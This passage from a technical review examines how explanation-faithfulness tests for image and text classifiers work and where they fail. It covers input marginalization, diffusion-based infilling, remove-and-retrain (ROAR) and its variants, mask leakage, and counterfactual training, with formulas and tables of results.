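Generators fill some gaps more realistically than others. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same type of generator as Chang and colleagues, one trained to fill holes inside scenes. It produced plausible background when replacing a bird, but when it had to generate the whole background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to it. This is a problem for sufficiency tests and the start of an insertion curve, where most of the image is missing, and for FIDO's search, which keeps a small region and generates everything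 else.

Agarwal and Nguyen therefore search for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction. Chang and colleagues had considered that search and rejected it because it produced more stray marks in the heatmaps. With 999 other classes, far more meaningless changes can lower the probability of one class than can raise it. Both search directions therefore have a drawback, one caused by the generator and the other by the classifier.

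### Averaging over likely words

For text, Kim and colleagues average over the words that could have stood in the gap, which they call input marginalization. They put the mask token in place of word $i$, and BERT returns a likelihood for every word in its vocabulary of about 30,000. The classifier then runs on the sentence once for each candidate $w$ whose likelihood exceeds 0.00001, and its outputs count in proportion to those likelihoods:

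$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) \approx \frac{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})}.$$

The word's importance is the log-odds of the predicted class on the original sentence minus the log-odds of this average.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which stands for an empty position, lowers this to 0.890, a surprisingly large drop for a comma. Averaging over realistic substitutes, weighted by the likelihood BERT assigns to each, has much less effect. Substituting "a" gives 0.977. Substituting "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns it a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

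Across 500 explanations of film-review sentences, input marginalization gave words that human annotators had labelled neutral an average score of 0.053, while padding gave them 0.175. Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test that replaced up to 20% of the tokens with samples from BERT. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for explanations made with an "unknown word" token and 0.528 for padding. They stopped at 20% because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the sentence is missing.

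### When the generator puts the evidence back

A generator that fills gaps well will often restore the original content, and then nothing has been removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that BERT correctly guessed the missing word in 49 to 65% of cases, depending on the data set. When it was right, it assigned that word an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86.

The consequence follows from a line of algebra. Let $p$ be the likelihood of the original word and $\bar f$ the classifier's average output over the other candidates. The fall in probability is

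$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\big] = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\big).$$

If $p$ is 0.98, the measured importance is one fiftieth of the effect of actually changing the word. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, which changes the numbers, but the score still goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

Pham and colleagues give the example of a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for takeoff, paired with one about preparing cars for racing. The classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction. The balloons are the obvious reason, but input marginalization gives "hot", "air" and "balloons" scores near zero because BERT assigns each word a likelihood above 0.96 given the other two. The scores stayed near zero all three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, so they reflect how predictable the words are in English more than how the classifier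 uses them. The low scores for neutral words are also in doubt, since Pham and colleagues found that input marginalization gives smaller scores to words in general.

As Pham and colleagues point out, even a perfect language model would give the same result as BERT. Zero is almost the right answer for how much information the sentence loses without "hot", because anyone can supply the missing word, but it may well be wrong about how much the classifier relied on that word. Input marginalization therefore raises the same dispute as conditional Shapley values, and the problem is more severe, because Shapley values would divide the credit among the three words, whereas removing one word at a time gives each of them almost nothing. Removing the whole phrase would avoid this, and Pham and colleagues suggest working with phrases, but a longer gap is harder to fill convincingly.

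Picard and colleagues raise the same objection for images, using a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation therefore highlights the snow. When the tester removes it, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the prediction stays the same and the correct explanation scores badly. If the tester removes the dog, the generator may add snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for a husky. Generated fills are therefore least reliable when a model depends on background, which is one of the faults people use heatmaps to find.

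The generator's other biases also affect the score. Suppose a language model tends to fill gaps in film reviews with praise. Removing "wonderful" from a good review then changes little, while removing "dreadful" from a bad one changes a lot, so the classifier appears to rely more on negative words. Chang and colleagues accept that their method can be only as good as its generator, though they expect this limit to shrink as generators improve. Better generators should add fewer misplaced features, such as a beak in the sky, but they will also be better at restoring features that were removed, such as snow, which can hide the classifier's reliance on them.

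Using the same generator in an explanation method and in the test that evaluates it can change which method scores best. Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out, which deletes the word, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. They ran two deletion tests, one that deletes the top-ranked words and one that replaces them with BERT's top prediction. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

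| Data and test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best on the test that alters text the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues used only the BERT version of the test and did not include plain deletion as a competing method, so their result doesn't show that input marginalization is more faithful.

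To avoid that bias, Pham and colleagues used tests that retrain the classifier. In these tests, input marginalization was never significantly better than plain deletion, and in one case it was significantly worse. They think this is because deleting a single word barely disturbs the classifier. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points on three data sets, although the predicted probability can change even when the label doesn't, as with the comma. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill those larger gaps, LIME's explanations did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests. So realistic fills seem worthwhile when a test removes a lot of the input, but hardly worthwhile for single words.

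### Steering the generator away from the class

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, try to keep the realism of generated fills while preventing them from restoring the evidence. Their test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, which produces images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The tester keeps the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and fills the rest with noise. After each step of the diffusion model, the kept pixels are overwritten with their original values, so they never change. Towards the end, the update to the other pixels follows

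$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished image and $y$ the predicted class. The first term moves the image towards what real photographs look like. The second, computed from the classifier under test, moves it away from anything that supports $y$. Zhu and colleagues switch on the second term only for the last 5% of the steps, because before then the image is too noisy for the classifier's response to mean much. The score is the classifier's confidence in $y$ at a range of removal levels, and higher is better.

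To check realism, they measured how well a detector could distinguish altered images from ordinary ones. The AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random altered image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.897 on images from ordinary insertion and deletion and 0.686 on images from FUD. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.878 and 0.645. FUD's images are much harder to detect, although the detector still does better than chance. Some of the gain doesn't require a diffusion model, since images from ROAD, a test that fills gaps in a far simpler way, scored 0.712 on ResNet-50.

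The curves were also smoother. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step and near 0 if it shows no trend. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, $\tau$ rose from 0.22 under insertion and deletion to 0.69 under FUD. The ranking of eleven explanation methods also changed. The method with the best insertion score came tenth under FUD, and the method that came first under FUD was fifth on insertion and ninth on deletion.

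Neither smoothness nor a new ranking shows that FUD is more accurate, and some of the evidence for its realism suggests that it restores information the tester removed. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's images score far better than other tests' images on standard measures of image quality. These measures compare an image with the original photograph, so a fill that restored everything the tester had removed would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues also report that when at least half the pixels remain, the generated images are almost indistinguishable from the originals, which meets the requirement for familiarity but suggests that much of the removed information has come back. The term that should prevent this acts only in the last steps, when the diffusion model has already determined most of the image.

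If so, the test could favour explanations whose top-ranked pixels are scattered. A generator can probably rebuild most of a photograph from a random half of its pixels, but not from one solid half. A random ranking might do well, and the published comparison of the eleven methods doesn't include one.

The second term moves an image against the classifier's gradient, which is also how researchers make adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a network. A fall in confidence under FUD may therefore come partly from such changes and not from missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues explain that FUD never keeps only the low-ranked pixels because the term would then amplify adversarial effects and make the result unstable. They add that a few patches of grass reveal little about whether a photograph shows a black cat or a white one. FUD therefore tests sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.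 It takes about four seconds per image at the setting they used, whereas blacking out pixels takes almost no time.

### Discounting unfamiliar inputs

Qiu and colleagues object that generated images can look convincing and still be off-manifold. They keep the grey patches and use the familiarity rating from their corrected deletion score to give less weight to outputs on unfamiliar images. They build this rating into RISE, LIME and sliding-window occlusion.

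A second network gives each image a rating $s$, from 0 to 1, for how closely its internal representation matches the nearest class. The product $s \times p(\text{class} \mid \text{altered image})$ estimates the probability that the image is familiar and belongs to the class.

That product falls when either part falls, which causes trouble for occlusion. The corrected importance of a patch is

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{original}) - s \times p(\text{class} \mid \text{altered image}).$$

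In an invented example, a tester covers a piece of empty sky and the classifier's probability stays at 0.90. Ordinary occlusion correctly gives the sky an importance of zero. If the grey square lowers the familiarity rating to 0.6, the corrected importance is $0.90 - (0.6 \times 0.90) = 0.36$. The correction has counted the image's strangeness as importance, which is the error it was supposed to remove. Leaving a strange image out of the average would ignore it, but multiplying its output by a small number treats it as strong evidence that the class is absent.

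The rating also mixes up the two demands. An ordinary photograph of an empty field might match no class closely and so get a low rating, even though it is realistic. An altered image can likewise get a lower rating because the tester has removed the object.

On Pascal VOC with ResNet-50, corrected occlusion did worse than plain occlusion on the ordinary deletion score (0.251 against 0.183, lower is better). It did slightly better on the corrected score (0.104 against 0.113), but that score uses the same rating as corrected occlusion itself. In a separate study, 39 people preferred the corrected heatmaps for all three methods. Their preference is evidence that the corrected heatmaps are plausible, though the study used only images where the two heatmaps visibly differed.

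The corrected version helped most clearly on images where RISE fails. In about 7% of cases, usually where the object fills the frame, the classifier's output hardly changes whichever part the mask covers, and RISE returns nearly the same heatmap for every image. The corrected version located the object much more often in these cases because the familiarity rating still varied from mask to mask when the probability did not. However, that variation reflects how the second network responds to the image, not how the classifier being explained behaves.

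## Does retraining on altered data remove the confound?

A grey patch is off-manifold only because the network's training images had no grey patches. A tester can therefore keep this crude replacement and train a new network on images that contain grey patches. ROAR (Remove And Retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, works this way. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for distribution shift.

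### How the test works

ROAR grades an explanation method in five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and use the explanation method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train new networks of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
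4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other fractions of pixels, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

A good method should lower accuracy more than a random ranking does. The new networks were trained throughout on images with average-coloured pixels, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of explanation methods on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap), removing the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of pixels. They also ran the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The two tests produced 540 altered data sets, and they trained five ResNet-50s on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. As a second control, they used a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge, without using the network.

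### Standard methods do worse than chance

Without retraining, three standard methods seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each method ranked highest. The methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Retraining reversed this result. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower accuracy indicates a better explanation.

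| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

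All three standard methods did worse than the random ranking, and this was also true at the other fractions, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute an explanation for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the 15 scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. (The table shows the versions based on plain gradients.) Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did very badly. On Food-101, networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 83.14% accuracy.

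Hooker and colleagues found keep-and-retrain less useful than remove-and-retrain because most methods scored within a narrow range. The two tests also ranked the methods differently. On ImageNet, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave an accuracy of 71.03% for Guided Backprop, 63.60% for a random ranking and 53.38% for VarGrad, which had been the best method in the removal test.

In the two tests on Birdsnap, networks reached 62.64% accuracy with the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, and 60.30% with the 10% it ranked lowest. A random 10% gave only about 38%. If a low rank meant that a pixel held little information, the lowest-ranked pixels would have done worse than random ones. Something other than unfamiliar inputs must therefore affect the scores.

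### The new network is not the one explained

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, which did not make the predictions being explained. Hooker and colleagues defend this by arguing that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, they conclude that either the original network did not use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information.

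The first inference can fail when the original network doesn't rely on the most informative features. For example, the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them might be right 80% of the time, when using the dogs themselves would give 95%. If the tester removes the snow, following a correct heatmap, and retrains, the new network learns to recognise the dogs and reaches 95%. If the tester instead removes the dogs, following an incorrect heatmap, the new network reaches only 80%. ROAR therefore ranks the incorrect heatmap higher. Well-trained networks usually do rely on the most informative features, which avoids the problem, but people often use heatmaps to check whether a particular network does.

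In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) propose changing the original network as little as possible. In one version of their test, they keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer, using a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves the network's internal features unchanged.

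When only the last layer is retrained, the frozen layers still receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, so some of the confound returns. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random 10% of pixels kept, accuracy was 63.34% after full retraining and 19.12% after retraining only the last layer. Part of that gap may come from the shorter training in the last-layer case. But in general, more retraining makes the altered inputs more familiar to the network and the result less informative about the original network.

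### Information that appears twice

Suppose two features contain the same information and the original model uses only one of them. A correct explanation identifies that one as important. When the tester removes it and retrains, the new model uses the other, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They recommend removing several different fractions of the features, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the copies are gone. For simple models that ignore some of their inputs, they say the tester must recompute the importance scores after each round of retraining. They could not do this at the scale of their own experiments and did not think deep networks needed it.

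*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) presents Recursive ROAR, a test for text that recomputes feature importance after each retraining. One of the paper's examples is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation identifies "great" as important, the tester replaces it with a mask token and retrains the model. The retrained model can still classify the review as positive from "liked", so a faithful explanation of that model should now identify "liked" as important. The tester masks that word too, and continues in steps of 10% of the words.

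Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, using a linear model's weights as the explanation. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the features in the correct order, whereas ordinary ROAR made the same explanation look worse. On real data, the two methods differed most on hospital records of about 2,200 words each, used to detect diabetes. Gradients beat random masking there only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores.

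They then compared explanation methods on eight data sets and two models: an older recurrent network with an attention layer, and RoBERTa. Their score is the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, as a percentage of the largest area possible. Zero means the explanation did no better than random, and 100% means performance fell at once to its level on fully masked text. The table gives some of the results. SST contains film reviews, and bAbI-3 contains artificial stories with questions whose answers depend on three sentences of the story.

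| Data and model | Attention | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, recurrent network | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SST, recurrent network | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| SST, RoBERTa | not tested | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| bAbI-3, recurrent network | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No method was best throughout. Integrated Gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, was the best method on SNLI with one model and worse than random with the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a tester has to measure it for each combination.

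Masking 10% of the words at once can still remove one copy of some information and leave another. RoBERTa's performance on the diabetes records fell to 55% when Madsen and colleagues masked ten words one at a time, in the order given by Integrated Gradients, but only to 65% when they masked about 51 words in a single step. Recomputing the scores also takes the test further from the original model, because every round after the first evaluates an explanation of a newly trained model. Madsen and colleagues accept that the test evaluates a type of model and not any particular trained copy.

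### When the hole reveals the label

A retrained network can also learn from the shape and position of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect explanation marks the object. The tester replaces the object with a patch of the average colour, and the retrained network learns that a patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score.

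Rong and colleagues describe this mask leakage with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if the first reveals nothing, and one bit if it settles a question with two equally likely answers. Write $C$ for the label, $M$ for the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

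The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add about the label once the mask is known, and it is the only term the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the label. The third is the information the mask would still add about the label once the altered image is known.

In the left-or-right example, the visible background adds no information, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the label, so the second is 1. The patch is visible in the altered image, so the third is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the tester could fill the hole so well that nobody could tell where it was, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0. Accuracy would then correctly fall to 50%.

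In practice, the masks leak a lot of class information. Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks alone, using black-and white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs. With masks from one method, a version of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% on the full photographs. Another network identified the pixels that held the average colour almost perfectly, so the masks were easy to recover from the altered images. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) also found masks that carried class information, in artificial data sets built from logical rules.

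Madsen and colleagues describe the same problem for text. Suppose an explanation marks "bad" as evidence in negative reviews, and the tester masks it there. The word then remains only in positive reviews ("not bad at all"), so a retrained model can learn to associate "bad" with praise. In their tests, RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at one point as more words were masked. They argue that leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. That holds for removal but not for keep-and-retrain, where high accuracy counts in the explanation's favor. Rong and colleagues describe a useless explanation that masks from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. Keep-and-retrain would give it a perfect score because the mask's position reveals the class.

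### Hiding the hole

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the replaced pixels hard to spot. They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the four that share a side twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

"A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods" introduces noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours are missing too, so the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

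On CIFAR-10 it made the rankings of eight explanation methods much more consistent. The table gives the correlations between rankings.

| Comparison | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
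| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate Integrated Gradients, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The accuracies with and without retraining agree less well than the rankings. When noisy linear imputation replaced the half of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, retrained networks reached 67.52% accuracy and the original network 45.63%. When the average colour replaced those pixels, the figures were 74.95% and 14.67%. Noisy linear imputation therefore cut the gap from 60 points to 22, a large improvement, but a substantial off-manifold effect remains. It also lowered the retrained accuracy by about 7 points, which is a rough estimate of how much the visible mask had helped the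 retrained networks.

The results were weaker on Food-101, which has larger photographs. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 for either order of removal. But without retraining, the correlation between the two orders of removal fell from 0.32 with the average colour to −0.03 with ROAD. Rong and colleagues note that many of the curves were very close together, so small differences could change the ranking, and that the two orders may test different abilities, in which case perfect agreement isn't desirable. On large photographs, the order of removal is still likely to affect which method ranks highest under ROAD.

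### Pixels that count against the label

Cai and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results of Integrated Gradients. The method gives some pixels negative scores, meaning that they count against the predicted class. In one of their examples, a handwritten 7, the negatively scored pixels form a 1. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so it removes these pixels last. In images of a 1, the same stroke counts in favour of the label, so ROAR removes it early. After the removal, the stroke appears mainly in images of a 7, and a retrained network can use it to recognise them. Cai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such shared features become more informative after removal.

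This fits the result on Birdsnap, where the lowest-ranked pixels were almost as useful as the highest-ranked. It also fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that the standard methods did slightly better than random once they squared the scores, since squaring moves strongly negative pixels to the top. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, but they beat the squared standard methods by a large margin, so the lack of negative scores explains only part of their success.

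Cai and colleagues recommend keep-and-retrain and think Hooker and colleagues dismissed it unfairly by comparing methods that give negative scores with methods that don't. On handwritten digits, networks trained without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reached 97.02% accuracy, against 78.62% for random removal, so Integrated Gradients does far worse than random ranking under ROAR. Networks trained on only its top 10% of pixels reached 98.99%, the best result of the three methods tested. Integrated Gradients also came first under keep-and-retrain on two other datasets, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was within the noise.

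They had expected Integrated Gradients to score best because of its theoretical properties, and they treat that result as evidence that the test is valid. This reasoning is circular if the test is supposed to check whether the theory holds in practice. Mask leakage, which improves scores under keep-and-retrain, may also have contributed to the high accuracies.

### Better scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, test ROAR using the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap without access to the network or the image therefore can't add information about the network. If blurring improves the ROAR score, a better score doesn't by itself show that an explanation contains more information about the network.

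They show this can happen with two features, each 0 or 1 at random, where the label equals the first feature. Some explanations rank the first feature highest and others the second, depending on the model. A model retrained without the first feature has 50% accuracy, which is chance, while one retrained without the second has 100%. If someone processes the importance scores so that the first feature always ranks highest, retrained accuracy is always 50%, the best possible result on this test. But the explanation is then the same for every model, so it gives no information about any of them.

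Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps in two ways and compared accuracy before and after blurring. They tested nine kinds of heatmap at three fractions of pixels on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of 200 bird species), which gives 81 comparisons. Under ROAR, one kind of blurring improved the score in 74 comparisons and the other in 76. Under ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, showed no clear effect.

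Although blurring adds no information, it might also make a heatmap more accurate by averaging out noise, just as averaging several readings from an unreliable thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the blurred rankings are worse. A comparison of two random rankings, which use no information about the network, is more decisive. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle. The table gives retrained accuracy on the bird photographs.

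| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Judged by retrained accuracy, a random rectangle would count as an excellent explanation compared with randomly scattered pixels, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot guess a whole missing object, such as a bird. Across explanation methods, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of the region they remove.

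Without retraining, the bias often runs the other way: scattered pixels can do more damage than a solid patch because they look so unusual. Retraining removes that advantage and leaves one for solid patches. This advantage reflects a real difference, since a solid patch holds more information that the rest of the image can't supply. But a tester who wants to know whether a smooth heatmap reflects the network should compare it with random patches of a similar shape, not scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting heatmap smoothness alongside the ROAR scores.

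### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. They treat an image as a point in space and an explanation as a direction. ROAR can move the point only along the axes, one pixel at a time, and it either keeps a pixel or deletes it. If either of two pixels is enough to separate the classes, accuracy falls only when both are deleted. ROAR then gives the same result for an explanation that scores them 1 and 2 as for one that scores them 2 and 1.

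GOAR subtracts a multiple of the explanation's scores from the image. The result may be off-manifold, so Park and colleagues add a little noise and use a diffusion model to turn it back into a realistic image. Then they retrain and count how many images the new networks misclassify at one or more strengths of the subtraction. An image stays in the count once it has been misclassified, because a large enough subtraction can make it recognisable again.

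One test of GOAR used artificial data with 64 features, all informative about the label, and mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct explanation. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased, but ROAR and ROAD gave the same scores however noisy the explanation was. Another experiment used simple models whose true feature weights are known. On census data, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each explanation picked out the true top features, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75. On the same data, another test, Eval-X, was better than GOAR at detecting whether an explanation's scores had the right sign.

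These comparisons may favour GOAR. In a simple model such as logistic regression, the gradient points in the same direction as the true weights. GOAR shifts the input along the explanation, which suits methods that return a gradient, and on real data it ranked gradients and SmoothGrad highest. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the output among the features and were not designed as directions in which to move an image. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

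The diffusion model is essential to GOAR. Without it, every explanation method scored worse than a random direction, because the retrained networks learned to recognise traces of the subtracted scores. This is another form of mask leakage, because the altered image contains traces of the explanation, which depends on the label.

### What the score measures

Papers still use ROAR results as evidence for new explanation methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after half the pixels were removed in the order its method ranked them, lower than for any competing method. It concludes that its method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. But this accuracy was measured on retrained networks, which did not make those decisions.

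The difference can be stated exactly. The information that a particular model $f$ loses depends on its conditional expectation, $E(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S)$. A newly trained network instead approximates the probability of the label given what it can see, and in ROAR it can usually see which features survived as well as their values:

$$p(y \mid x_S, S).$$

This expression doesn't contain $f$, so the original model affects the result only through the explanation's choice of $S$. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label a new network of that design can still use in the altered data. That is the right quantity for a hospital that wants to know which measurements it could stop collecting without making a retrained model less accurate, provided the same measurements are removed for every patient. ROAR measures a particular model's reliance on its inputs only if that model had already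 learned to use the information in the data well and the choice of $S$ reveals nothing more about the label.

Choosing the removed features at random during training would prevent the network from learning what an explanation's choice of $S$ reveals. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model on random masks for this reason. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a model on masked text, then applies the recursive procedure to it without retraining between rounds.

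## Can the model itself be made to accept missing features?

ROAR requires training new networks for every explanation method it evaluates. Several later fixes instead train one network on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, so that such inputs fall within its training distribution, and use it to evaluate any explanation. Another fix takes less compute because it leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its outputs. Depending on the fix, the scores may describe the model in use, a modified copy, or a separate model built for the test.

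### Training on text with missing words

In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues double each training batch by adding, for every complete text, a copy with the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. When words were removed from the sentence pairs of SNLI, BERT models trained this way lost up to 22.9 points less accuracy than ordinary ones, and the choice of replacement value hardly mattered any more. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets, and the largest loss was 1.46 points, on questions about clinical trials.

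The shortened copy keeps the original label, even though "Not dull, and beautifully shot" might well be negative without "not". Hase and colleagues defend this by arguing that an optimal model would allow for the gaps and return the probability of each label given the visible words, $p(y \mid x_S)$. For an ideal model, this equals the average output over realistic ways of filling the gaps, so the off-manifold effect would be zero. Real models fall short of this. For example, a model might return 0.99 on a complete text where 0.90 would be right, but return the correct 0.90 once a comma is removed. The comma would then get an importance of 0.09, although it carries no information.

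Counterfactual Training greatly changed the erasure scores. The table shows results for random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. The figures are in percentage points, and lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Data set | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
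|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

A negative sufficiency score means the model was more confident given only the chosen words than given the whole text. On SNLI, random search found such words for the ordinary model but not for the one trained on text with gaps. Comprehensiveness fell on every data set, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ.

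Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 1 or 0. Erratic outputs help the search because it keeps only the best result. Suppose a model gives a full text a probability of 0.90 and gives random sets of its words probabilities that follow a bell curve around 0.60. The best of 1,000 random sets will score about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the search finds a set that scores about 0.70, for a sufficiency of 0.20. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it finds one that scores about 0.92, for a sufficiency of −0.02, even though the sets are no more informative on average.

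The training may also have changed what the models rely on. A model trained to classify from a twentieth of the words learns to use backup evidence, so removing the main evidence affects its predictions less. This would lower comprehensiveness, but it should improve sufficiency. On SNLI, sufficiency got much worse, so the easier search is the better explanation there. On BoolQ, sufficiency improved slightly while comprehensiveness fell, so backup evidence may account for part of the change.

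Counterfactual Training also changed the ranking of explanation methods. On SNLI with ordinary models, Anchors, which looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better). With Counterfactual Training, LIME did better (27.08 against 30.96). The training changes both the explanations and the model used to evaluate them, so it's unclear which change caused the reversal.

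### Exploiting the gap on purpose

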